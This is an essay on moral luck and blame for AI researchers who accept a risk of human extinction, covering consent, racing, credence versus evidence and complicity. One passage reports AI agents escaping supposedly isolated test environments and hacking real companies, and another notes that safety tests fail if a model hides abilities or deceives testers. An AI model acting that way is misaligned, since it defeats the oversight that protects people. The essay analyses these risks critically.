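The woman's complaint may be weaker than it looks, because it depends on how likely the project is to cure her in time. The child can also reply that being killed by somebody's gamble is worse than not being rescued. But if neither reply is enough, one patient's hope of a cure could justify risking everyone's life. Most people would conclude that the number of people at risk matters after all.

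### Who could agree to it?

If the passengers in the taxi had agreed to the jump, they could hardly complain about the risk afterwards. But showing that a gamble is in people's interest is not the same as getting their agreement. A patient may refuse an operation that would almost certainly help her, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her.

This medical idea of informed consent is hard to apply to a project that affects everyone. Häggström draws on Pak-Hang Wong's work on informed consent to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest comparison to AI in the literature, since both could have enormous effects on virtually everyone. He thinks that letting any one person veto a project would halt technological progress, along with the wealth it creates.

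Majority approval avoids that result, but it is not individual consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". If two passengers wanted to jump the bridge and the third refused, the driver could let her out first, but nobody can opt out of the risk from Owen's project while it runs.

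Häggström concludes that informed consent is the wrong standard for decisions on this scale, but he still thinks AI companies need democratic approval. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. He says we have none of this now.

Even an election like that would exclude children, and voters in one country cannot accept a risk on behalf of people in another. William Saunders suggests a more flexible standard in *Principles for the AGI race*. Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and left after losing trust in the company's leadership. He thinks anyone making such a decision should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority circumstances allow, ideally from the public and from people in other countries. At the very least, he thinks the decision should involve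 people who do not have a lot of money or power at stake.

A vote in favour would give Owen an answer to part of the charge against him, that he treated other people's lives as his to gamble with. It would not prove that the risk was worth taking, and those who voted against it would still have a complaint. Owen cannot use this defence if he never sought approval beyond his company.

### Cures and other dangers

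Owen can still argue that the benefits justify the risk even if no one agreed to it. Saunders accepts that benefits count, but he wants overwhelming evidence that they exceed the risks. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, because a small error in the estimates could reverse the result. He thinks a ratio of ten might be enough if the developer is confident that the estimates are not wrong by a factor of ten. He also wants independent reviewers to check the case for bias.

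The benefits must also be ones Owen could not get more safely. Suppose that waiting ten years for better safety methods would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%. That would save 720 million lives on average, or about one in eleven of the people now alive. If lives are all that count, Owen can justify going ahead now only if the delay would cause more deaths than that. His case is much better if waiting would not lower the risk, but he needs some reason to think it wouldn't.

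He might add that AI would protect humanity from other dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change. Suppose these carry a 5% chance of ending humanity and AI would cut it to 1%. If the AI itself carries a 2% risk, the total falls from 5% to about 3%, so building it makes people safer. With Owen's 10% risk, the total rises to almost 11%. The argument can therefore support a risk like Aaronson's but not Owen's. For AI with a 10% risk to lower the total, the other dangers would have to be more than 10% likely to end humanity, and AI would have to remove most of them.

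Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century far above 2% even before AI. But he adds that the rise of AI has not lowered it and may make the world more volatile. A developer who relies on this argument has to explain how his system would make a nuclear war less likely, since a powerful new technology could also help start one.

### If we don't build it, someone else will

Developers can also argue that rivals will build dangerous AI anyway. One version of this argument is that stopping would make no difference because someone else would do the same work. That is a poor justification, since a hired killer cannot excuse himself by saying that his client would have hired someone else. Häggström compares this attitude to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off when all do so. He accepts that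 the attitude helps explain what the companies do, but stresses that explaining their behavior does not automatically excuse it.

The better version of the argument is that the world will be safer if the more careful developer wins. Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people, and justifying it by saying that it helps you win and that the world is better off if you win than if your rival does. Suppose a rival company will certainly build the system, with a 15% chance of replacing humanity, unless Owen builds it first, with a 10% chance. If Owen is sure to win, his project lowers everyone's risk by a third. He could then justify it to each person, because it improves everyone's prospects.

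But entering the race may change the odds. Suppose Owen has only an even chance of winning, and haste raises his risk to 14% and his rival's to 20%. The overall risk is then 17%, higher than if he had stayed out. The industry's history suggests this danger is real. As Häggström tells it, the founders of DeepMind wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Distrust of DeepMind helped bring about OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and later xAI. Each group added a competitor, though it may have sincerely believed it would be more careful than the others.

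The rival may be a country instead of a company. When people point to China, Häggström replies that its leaders are unlikely to be any keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is a reason to think an agreement is possible, though leaders who want to avoid a disaster may still misjudge how close they are to one. Saunders says he fears an authoritarian state developing dangerous technology, but he is more afraid of both sides cutting corners on safety.

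He therefore sets conditions for anyone who feels forced to race. They should decide in advance what would make them stop, keep checking how close their rivals really are, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. Negotiation may fail, but it has little downside compared with racing, and it can't succeed if nobody tries it. If Owen did none of these things, he cannot honestly say that his rivals left him no choice.

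## Whose probability estimate should decide how much blame is due?

Every calculation about Owen's gamble has used his own estimate of 10%. A colleague doing the same work might put the risk at one in 10,000 and think Owen is being dramatic. If we blame each person according to his own estimate, Owen is taking a terrible risk and his colleague is just doing a job. If we use some other estimate, one of them may be badly wrong about how much risk he is taking.

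### Belief, evidence and chance

Suppose an engineer lets a lorry cross an old bridge. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, which is her credence, but the inspection report she has just read supports a figure of 20%, which is the evidential probability. A crack that nobody has found makes the collapse certain, so the objective chance, meaning how likely the collapse is given all the facts about the bridge, is 100%.

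The three numbers can differ just as much for AI. Whether a system will escape human control depends largely on facts about it that are settled before its release, such as the goals it acquired in training. Someone who knew all those facts might put the chance close to 0% or close to 100%. Owen's estimate is 10% mostly because he does not know which kind of system he has built.

### The second-best drug

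The philosopher Frank Jackson offered a well-known case against the view that people ought to do whatever will in fact turn out best. In a version set out by Holly Smith (2022) in *Moral Decision Guides*, Dr Jill is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug B would partly cure him. One of Drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and on Jill's evidence each is equally likely to be the cure. If she does nothing, he can never be cured.

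| Treatment | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drug B is not the best treatment in either situation, and Jill knows it. If she ought to do what is in fact best, she ought not to prescribe B. Yet virtually everyone agrees that a conscientious doctor would prescribe it. Many philosophers conclude that what a person ought to do depends on her evidence or beliefs, not on facts hidden from her. If Jill prescribed Drug A, a lucky result would not prove her right, just as with the basketball coach. Owen is in much the same position if his system turns out never to have been dangerous.

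Objectivists think that whether an act is wrong depends on the facts, including those hidden from the agent. Graham gives a qualified defence of this view in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In one of his cases, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All her evidence suggests that this is harmless, but flipping the switch would set off a bomb that kills twenty people. An objectivist says it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, but she would be blameless, like someone who takes another person's identical jacket by mistake. Chen would even be blameworthy for *not* flipping it, since as far as she knows, she would be refusing to help for no reason.

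Jill's case is harder for objectivists because she knows Drug B is the wrong choice by their standard. As Holly Smith reports, Graham replies that some wrongs are worse than others. Killing John would be much worse than curing him only partly, so a conscientious doctor accepts the lesser wrong to avoid risking the greater one. Graham thinks when we say Jill "ought" to prescribe B, we mean only that it is the sensible way to pursue her goals. A devil choosing between a plague and an earthquake could use the word in the same sense. Smith objects that Jill ought to prescribe B even if she has no interest in acting morally. Graham later tied the word to the goals Jill ideally should have, but Smith answers that those are moral goals, so the "ought" is still moral.

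Smith's argument seems stronger, but the disagreement matters less for blame than one might expect. Graham agrees with Smith about what a conscientious person would do, and he doesn't think hidden facts determine whether Chen is blameworthy. An objectivist can therefore say that Owen did nothing wrong if his system was harmless all along, and still blame him for taking the risk.

That leaves the choice between judging Owen by what he believed and judging him by what his evidence supported. According to Graham, Jackson goes by the person's beliefs about the facts, while Zimmerman goes mainly by the person's evidence.

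### Four researchers

We cannot use Owen's case to choose between these views, because his evidence supports his belief. Suppose he has three colleagues. Nadia believes the risk is 0.01%, although her evidence supports 10%. Felix believes it is 10%, although his evidence supports only 0.01%. Hugo believes it is 0.01%, and his evidence supports that.

The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute written for American states to adapt, has terms for most of these states of mind, including the definition of recklessness already applied to Owen. A person is negligent if he should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but isn't, and his failure to notice it departs grossly from the care a reasonable person would take. For recklessness, the gross departure is from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. The Code does not give a percentage for "substantial". A person causes a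 result *knowingly* only if he is aware that it is practically certain, so not even Owen would be knowingly bringing about humanity's replacement.

Blame may also depend on how someone came to be wrong about the risk. Wieland (2020) describes two rival views in *Ethics of ignorance*. Volitionists hold that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. Attributionists hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern.

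To compare the verdicts, suppose that the project's benefits would justify a 0.01% risk of replacement but not a 10% risk. That is generous to the project, since a 0.01% risk of extinction still amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that none of the four systems could ever have escaped human control, though nobody knew this.

| | Owen | Nadia | Felix | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 10% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.01% |
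| Evidence supports | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Wrong, going by beliefs? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong, going by evidence? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong, going by hidden facts? | No | No | No | No |
| State of mind under the Code | Reckless | Negligent, if her mistake was gross | Probably neither | Neither |
| Blameworthy, for volitionists? | Only if he thinks the work is wrong | Only if she knew she should have looked harder | Only if he thinks the work is wrong | No |
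| Blameworthy, for attributionists? | Yes, if he cares too little about the people at risk | Yes, if that is why she got it wrong | Yes, if he cares too little about the people at risk | No |

Nadia's case is awkward for the view that people should be judged by their own beliefs. If she reached her low estimate through sloppy thinking, then on this view the sloppiness made it permissible for her to endanger everyone. A defender can reply that she acted permissibly given her beliefs, and that we should blame her for the sloppy thinking instead. This places the fault earlier, as with the host who could have labelled his jars of sugar and arsenic.

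Judging people by their evidence also has a problem, because they cannot always tell what their evidence supports. Holly Smith thinks an acceptable moral theory must offer guidance that everyone can use whenever they have to decide. Telling Nadia to follow her evidence is little help if she has misread it without realizing it. It can also be unclear what evidence she has. If the safety reports are unread in her inbox, her fault may be failing to collect the evidence rather than failing to follow it.

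The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case similar to Felix's, imagined by the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead. This time the arsenic is real, and she dies. Dorfman had no good reason to believe it was arsenic, but that hardly makes him less to blame. His belief was true, however, whereas Felix's estimate is far too high. Zimmerman and the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji hold that this difference doesn't matter, since someone can be blameworthy for a harmless act if he believes he is doing wrong.

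Most people would probably think badly of both Nadia and Felix. Nadia exposed everyone to a risk that her evidence showed to be large. Felix did not, but he was willing to. We can make sense of both reactions if we use each person's evidence to judge what they ought to have done, and their credence to judge what sort of fault lay behind what they did. Owen fares worst on this approach because the risk was high according to both his evidence and his credence.

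### What insiders have said

Some real researchers state beliefs much like Owen's. On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, publicly resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within two days, two colleagues who had not resigned backed him (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Fortune). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

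The other was Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", in a post quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Marks thought this could happen in the next few years, and observed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

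Amodei gave his range of 10 to 25% in 2023 and may have changed his mind since. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers, most of whom did not work at the leading companies. According to Nolan, the typical respondent put the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worried about AI may have been more likely to answer.

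None of these figures measures quite the same thing as Owen's 10%, which is the risk from his own project. Hubinger's figure covers AI from every developer over ten years, and that risk might barely change if he resigned. A critic therefore cannot simply quote it as the risk that Hubinger personally imposes on everyone, though he knows it is the risk of the enterprise he has joined.

Others think the risk is very small. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". They argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to preserve humanity. An AI could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which they think is a long way off. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on today's language models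 could become superintelligent on their own. Neither piece gives a percentage, and "extremely unlikely" might mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, so it is hard to say how far apart the two sides are.

### The price of candour

The Code treats recklessness as a worse state of mind than negligence, a ranking that, as *The Essence of Culpability* notes, presupposes that a reckless person is more culpable than a negligent one. Owen counts as reckless because he worked out the risk and carried on, while a colleague who never asked how dangerous the work was counts as negligent at most. That seems unfair to Owen, and it gives laboratories a reason to discourage people from asking about the danger.

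The response to Hubinger and Marks suggests that being candid about the risk can attract more blame. Newport found their posts stunning, and described them as claims to be building a weapon of mass destruction with no interest in stopping. He doubts that the weapon exists, but was angry largely because people who believed in it were going ahead. Staff at a company who said nothing would have given him much less reason to be angry.

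Part of the unfairness disappears if we separate holding a belief from stating it. Owen is reckless because he thinks the risk is 10%, and he would be just as reckless if he told nobody. A colleague who privately agrees with him but reassures the public is worse, because she also denies other people the chance to object. Owen's honesty therefore counts in his favour, though it does not justify the project.

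Owen is harder to compare with someone who has nothing to hide because she never asked. Under the Code, where an offence requires someone to know that a fact exists, being aware of a high probability that it exists is enough, unless he actually believes that it does not. A manager who is almost sure that the test logs record an attempted escape therefore counts as knowing it, even if he leaves them unopened. But this rule would not cover a researcher who merely thought that there might be something in them.

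### When ignorance is no excuse

Holly Smith has called ignorance of what one is doing "the pre-eminent example of an excuse that forestalls blame" (quoted in Talbert 2013, *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*). What she calls a "benighting act" can make this excuse fail. It is an earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant later, such as declining to read the safety reports.

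But someone may perform a benighting act in ignorance too. Suppose Nadia skipped the reports because she thought they were routine. According to volitionists such as Rosen and Zimmerman, she is to blame for skipping them only if she knew that she should not, or if she is to blame for not knowing. To settle whether she is to blame for not knowing, we have to ask the same question about an earlier choice, such as deciding not to attend the safety briefings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the search ends only at an act that she performed while fully believing it was wrong, and if there was no such act, she is blameless.

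Rosen supports this by pointing out that people cannot choose what to believe. They can only take steps such as asking questions, keeping careful notes and stopping to think. If Nadia took the steps an ordinarily prudent person would take and still estimated the probability at 0.01%, he thinks there is nothing to blame her for.

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, replies that this argument fails to distinguish false belief from mere ignorance. Like the host with the swapped sugar, Anne innocently mistakes cyanide for sugar and spoons it into Bill's coffee, so she is not to blame. Alice also spoons cyanide into someone's coffee, but she thinks it is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. Nobody would accept her not knowing which it was as an excuse. Harman concludes that mere ignorance does not excuse someone, though a false belief may. Rosen later granted that ignorance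 does nothing to excuse people like Alice.

Harman's distinction largely answers the worry about candour, because it puts a researcher who never asks about the risk in a weaker position than one who asks carefully and gets the wrong answer. Nadia has a belief that would justify her work if it were true, but a researcher who has never asked may not. If it has occurred to him that the system might be dangerous, he is closer to Alice than to Anne, and he is directly to blame for going ahead. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero similarly argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be blameworthy for doing it, even if he is not to blame for being unsure.

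Some researchers may avoid the question because they would not like the answer. Harman credits Michelle Moody-Adams with observing that people who profit from a practice often fail to see that it is wrong because they do not want to. Harman adds that such motivated ignorance may be blameworthy even if the person has handled his beliefs properly in every other respect. A well-paid engineer with shares in his company has an obvious financial motive to find the reassuring arguments persuasive. That motive does not show that the arguments are bad, and sceptics outside the industry accept some of them without sharing it.

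FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, also denies that blame must trace back to knowing wrongdoing. He thinks people can be culpable if their ignorance comes from vices such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity, and if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. The philosopher Neil Levy objects that an arrogant man does not see his arrogance as a fault. He therefore sees no reason to reconsider his views, so it may be unreasonable to expect him to. This objection is weaker when applied to researchers whose colleagues keep telling them to reconsider.

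Volitionism excuses moral ignorance as well as ignorance of fact, so Owen is not blameworthy just for knowingly taking a risk. He must also believe that taking it is wrong. He might have thought hard about the ethics and sincerely but mistakenly concluded that humanity is safer if his team builds advanced AI first. A volitionist would then excuse him, provided that he did not knowingly neglect his thinking. This means that nobody could be to blame for even the most dangerous projects, so long as the people in charge had persuaded themselves that they were doing the right thing.

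Harman rejects this. She thinks people have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do, and that they are often blameworthy for failing to, even if they have thought long and carefully. In her view, a ruthless businessman who decides that his methods are fair after discussing them at length with his brother is still to blame for them, and is morally unlucky in the circumstances that made him think as he does. This is constitutive luck, so anyone who relies on the Control Principle will resist her view. But without a view like hers, it is hard to condemn anyone who does terrible things with a clear conscience.

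### Do they mean it?

These verdicts assume that Owen really has a credence of 10%. Richards and colleagues doubt that most AI researchers take the danger that seriously. They ask why people who thought superintelligent AI was a plausible threat to everyone's existence would not stop all AI research at once, or even bomb the data centres. They suspect that most researchers would reject such measures, and infer that "at some level" these researchers recognise extinction as a distant possibility.

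This inference is weak. Someone can believe in a 10% risk and still oppose bombing data centres because bombing them would kill people and might not work. They can also keep their job for reasons other than doubting that estimate. Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Some behaviour also fits the stated beliefs. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

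The survey answers provide better grounds for doubt. The typical answer was 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The two figures need not come from the same people, but they suggest that the wording of a question can double the result. Respondents who give a number only to fill in a box on a form may have no settled opinion.

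If Owen's 10% is like that, it should make little difference to what he does. He would not argue for a larger safety team because of it, or expect his manager to be alarmed when he mentions it. He might then be less reckless than he sounds, but he would also have told the public that there was a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe without checking whether he believed it. Recklessness also does not require a percentage, so if Owen realises that the danger is substantial and puts it out of his mind, it does not matter whether he could defend 10% against 8%.

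Judging him by the evidence avoids having to work out what he believed, but someone still has to decide what the evidence supports. If Häggström is right that nobody has a reliable estimate for a new model, the evidence may not support any single figure.

### Experts who differ a hundredfold

Suppose one well-informed expert puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, and Owen, with no reason to trust either more, thinks they are equally likely to be right. His estimate should then be the average, 5.05%, almost all of which comes from the pessimist's figure. Even if he were 90% sure that the optimist was right, he should still put the risk at about 1.1%.

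Some forecasters would instead use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. That gives 1%, on the assumption that the two experts are wrong by the same factor in opposite directions. Whichever method Owen uses, he cannot reasonably adopt the lower figure just because the experts disagree. To justify an estimate near 0.1%, he needs a reason to think the pessimist is almost certainly mistaken.

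An optimist may have a reason to discount a pessimist's estimate. The pessimist might rely on a simple argument that the optimist has answered. Or a hundred pessimists might all have learned their figure from the same book, in which case counting each of them separately would exaggerate the evidence. The same is true of optimists who share an employer. We should weigh the number of independent reasons on each side, which an outsider will find hard to count.

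If the evidence supports a range of figures, the optimist and the pessimist may both be reasoning well. The optimist would then have a better excuse than Nadia, whose evidence clearly supported 10%. But that excuse doesn't by itself permit the optimist to act as though her figure were the only reasonable one. Similarly, even if Alice had an excellent excuse for being unable to tell sugar from cyanide, her inability would have been a reason to put neither in the coffee.

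### How low an estimate can go

Hugo believes that the risk is only 0.01%, and his evidence supports that figure. It may be much harder to be in his position than the table suggests. A very low estimate usually rests on an argument, and the argument may be flawed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg are known for pressing this point about improbable catastrophes. The probability of a catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

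P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose Hugo has an argument that the risk is 0.01%, but he thinks there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 10%. His overall estimate should then be about 0.11%, eleven times the figure he started with. Nearly all of that, 0.1%, comes from the chance that he has made a mistake. To keep the total below 0.02%, he would have to be about 99.9% sure that his argument was sound.

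The same reasoning has little effect on high estimates. If Owen has an argument that the risk is 10%, but there is a one-in-five chance that the argument is flawed and he would otherwise put the risk at 0.01%, his estimate falls only to about 8%.

Häggström describes two weaknesses in the safety tests that companies run, and both could undermine an argument like Hugo's. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and people keep discovering new abilities in models long after release. The tests also become unreliable if a model is able and inclined to deceive the people running them. In its technical report on GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but said the risks needed further research. Häggström compares this with the 1940s report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere,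 which also ended by recommending more work on its own argument.

A sceptic can fairly question the 10% in Hugo's calculation, because if one reassuring argument fails, others may still hold. For example, someone who accepts that AI systems need people to maintain them has a reason to expect safety even if the tests prove worthless. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is only one in 10,000. But arguments about AI often share assumptions. The testing and maintenance arguments would both fail if a system could hide its abilities in testing and then trick people into maintaining it or pay them to do so.

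Very low estimates are therefore possible, but they need several well-tested, independent arguments. A researcher who has only a hunch that everything will be fine is in Nadia's position, not Hugo's.

### What the break-ins gave notice of

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part in the attack. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. Marks referred to such cases when he wrote that models had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments and into real-world companies", though nobody had asked them to.

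Before these events, a researcher could say that agents broke out of tests and attacked outsiders only in thought experiments or staged demonstrations. Now, anyone who works on such systems can hardly claim not to know that this may really happen. The events are still far from showing that agents could replace humanity, because the agents attacked companies, and people found out and intervened.

The break-ins should raise Hugo's estimate by more than this might suggest. Suppose he thinks such events were four times as likely if his reassuring argument is flawed as if it is sound. His probability that it is flawed then rises from 1% to about 3.9%, and his estimate of the risk from 0.11% to about 0.4%. Someone who thought the break-ins were equally likely either way could keep his estimate unchanged, but he would have to explain why.

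Newport thinks the danger comes from a narrow type of agent with hacking tools, few restrictions and days of unsupervised running time. Millions of programmers use ordinary coding agents without trouble, and he reports that OpenAI searched tens of millions of records of such agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. If he is right, someone improving an ordinary coding assistant learned little from the break-ins about the risk of her own work.

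But Newport's reading implies more blame for researchers who build the dangerous type. He thinks companies could stop developing it with almost no loss of expected revenue. If the hazard comes from a few reversible design choices, people who know about the break-ins and keep making those choices have less excuse than they would if nobody understood what caused the danger.

Sceptics who continue their work because they expect a warning also take on a duty to watch for one. Richards and colleagues argue that there are natural checkpoints on the way to extinction, so people will know in advance if the threat becomes more credible. The checkpoints they describe include a fully automated economy and AI control of weapons of mass destruction. The break-ins were neither, so a researcher who shares their view can say that no checkpoint has been reached. But his duty to watch means he cannot decide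 after each surprise that it was not the sort of warning he meant.

None of this applies retroactively, because a researcher who left the field in 2025 could not have learned from events in 2026. A fair judge has to go by the evidence available while the researcher was working, which is hard to do once the result is known. For those who stayed, the question arises again whenever new evidence appears. Someone who was in Hugo's position in June 2026 and has not revised his estimate since may now be in Nadia's.

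## How does luck in job, role and colleagues affect one researcher's blame?

Ruth and Owen have each represented a whole project so far, but hundreds of people build an advanced AI system, and where each of them works depends partly on chance. Suppose three graduates, Iris, Leo and Mei, are equally able and equally willing to do this work, despite thinking it carries a serious risk of replacement. Iris takes a job at a laboratory whose system eventually replaces humanity. Leo would have worked there too, but his only offer came from a start-up with the same ambitions, which runs out of money before it trains anything powerful. Mei would have accepted either job, but no recruiter called her and it never occurred to her to apply, so she teaches mathematics.

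Leo's luck is much like Owen's, because he joined a dangerous project and nothing came of it. Mei never had to choose.

### The collaborator and the emigrant

Mei resembles Nagel's emigrant, who would have collaborated with the Nazis if he had stayed in Germany. In one version of the case, his employer transfers him to Argentina in 1929, where he leads a blameless life.

The philosopher Norvin Richards thinks the emigrant deserves the same judgment as a collaborator who stayed. Zimmerman, who judges Georg by what he would have done, agrees. On this view, Mei and Iris are equally blameworthy. Richards adds that outsiders are rarely entitled to condemn the emigrant, because what people do is usually the best evidence of what they would have done.

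*Moral Luck Defended* (Hanna 2012) explains why someone would blame people for what they would have done. If luck cannot affect blame, the emigrant and the collaborator deserve the same amount, so either the emigrant deserves a lot or the collaborator deserves little. Every wrongdoer has a possible counterpart who never got the chance to do wrong, so excusing the collaborator would mean excusing every wrongdoer. The only alternative seems to be blaming the emigrant as much as the collaborator.

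Hanna rejects Zimmerman's view, partly because of an example. Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's, and he avoids driving past while it is open because he knows he would give in. Hanna denies that this makes him as culpable as someone who breaks the promise. Similarly, a researcher who refuses to speak to recruiters because she knows she could not resist an offer seems much less blameworthy than one who joins. Zimmerman's defenders could say that what people would do counts only if they cannot control whether they face the temptation. But then Jimmy would become as culpable as a promise-breaker once the restaurant closed for good, since he would no longer have that control. The researcher would likewise become as culpable as Iris once the laboratory stopped hiring.

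Hanna's example of Jenny, who would collaborate under a tyranny she will never live under, raises a different difficulty. Hanna thinks people are culpable when they respond too weakly to compelling reasons. Jimmy may have reason to work on his weakness, because he could easily end up outside the restaurant, but Jenny has no comparable reason to prepare for something like Nazi Germany. Mei is somewhere in between. If AI companies recruit heavily at her university, she has some reason to think about what she would say to them, but she would have had none if she had been born in 1850.

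Hanna does feel some unease about Georg, Zimmerman's would-be assassin, in a version where a truck blocks his shot. He attributes this to Georg's having tried to kill someone and been stopped by luck. Leo is closer to Georg than to the emigrant, since he took the job and did the work. The case for blaming Leo as much as Iris is therefore much stronger than the case for blaming Mei as much as Iris.

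Hanna also argues that the Control Principle does not entail its corollary about comparing two people. This seems right for Iris and Mei. Iris controlled whether she accepted the job, so blaming her for accepting it is consistent with the principle. Mei's luck in not facing the choice doesn't reduce the control Iris had.

Iris had a chance to become blameworthy and Mei did not, but this may not be unfair, because such a chance can also be a chance to earn praise. Philip Swenson illustrates this with two women who each walk along a river. One comes across a drowning child. She has a 90% chance of rescuing him, which would earn her 10 units of praise, and a 10% chance of failing to, which would earn her 90 units of blame. Her expected total is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. The other woman meets nobody, so her total is also zero, and neither starts with an advantage. Praise and blame might not balance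 exactly for Iris, but her luck was not simply bad, because the offer also gave her the chance to turn down a famous laboratory on principle.

### Two bullets and one death

Luck also affects how much a person contributes to an outcome. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* compares two cases. In Victim, two assassins who know nothing of each other shoot the same man, and either bullet would have killed him. In Hardy Victim, the man is unusually tough and dies only because both bullets hit him. The assassins have the same intentions in both cases, and none of them knows how tough his target is.

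Bernstein starts from the principle that someone's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their causal contribution to it. But it is unclear which assassins contributed more. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin in Victim did enough on his own to kill the man, while each assassin in Hardy Victim did only part of what was needed. If causing something means that it would not have happened otherwise, the assassins in Hardy Victim contributed more, because the man would have lived if one of them had not fired. The man in Victim would have died anyway. Bernstein does not choose between these ideas, but on either of them, the toughness of the target changes how responsible each assassin is, although no assassin controls it. She calls this "proportionality luck".

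Iris's share of the responsibility could vary in the same way. Suppose she develops a training method that makes her laboratory's system powerful enough to escape human control. She is like an assassin in Victim if a colleague has an equally good method ready, and like an assassin in Hardy Victim if the system becomes dangerous only when somebody combines her method with a colleague's, but she may never find out which situation she is in.

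Colleagues affect credit as well as blame. Bernstein imagines a weapon that will launch at a group of children only if five soldiers all press their buttons. Four press and one refuses, so the weapon does not launch and the soldier who refused is the hero. If another soldier had also refused, neither refusal would have been necessary to prevent the launch, but it is hard to see why either man would then be less admirable.

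Talbert (2024), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses cases like Bernstein's to argue that outcomes do not affect blameworthiness. Suppose you know all about the assassins' motives and plans, and then a lecture on metaphysics convinces you that causes transfer energy. You may change your mind about who contributed more to a death, but Talbert thinks this gives you no reason to reconsider who is more to blame. If so, the size of a person's contribution does not affect how blameworthy they are. An outcome could plausibly count against someone only through their contribution to it, so it doesn't affect their blameworthiness either. Talbert's argument leaves open what people are responsible *for*. *Against resultant moral luck* (2022) also concludes that degrees of causation are a problem for the view that outcomes affect blameworthiness.

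A defender of resultant luck could say that causing a catastrophe adds a fixed amount of blame, however small the contribution. That would answer Talbert, but it would give a technician at a large laboratory who wrote a few lines of the training code the same extra blame as the chief executive who ordered the project, which is hard to accept. If the extra blame instead grows with the contribution, we again need a theory of causation before we can say how much blame anyone deserves.

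### Joining without making a difference

Iris might say she made no difference, because somebody just as good would have taken her job. This is the argument that rivals would build it anyway, applied to a single employee.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), makes a person accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. She is accountable regardless of how much difference she actually makes. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* illustrates this with the Allied bombing of Dresden. One airman may have had no effect on how many civilians died, but there would be something wrong with him if he said that he therefore didn't care what happened.

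Kutz reasons that people who share a goal each act in order to achieve it. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, each can say "we had a picnic", although neither purchase is itself a picnic. Similarly, a group member can truthfully say "we did it" even when she cannot say "I did it".

Employees often reply that they never shared the goal. Kutz imagines Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on technology that is likely to end up in weapons. The Defense Department funds her research. She says, "I only work in the lab." Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. An AI researcher who says he only makes training runs faster is in much the same position.

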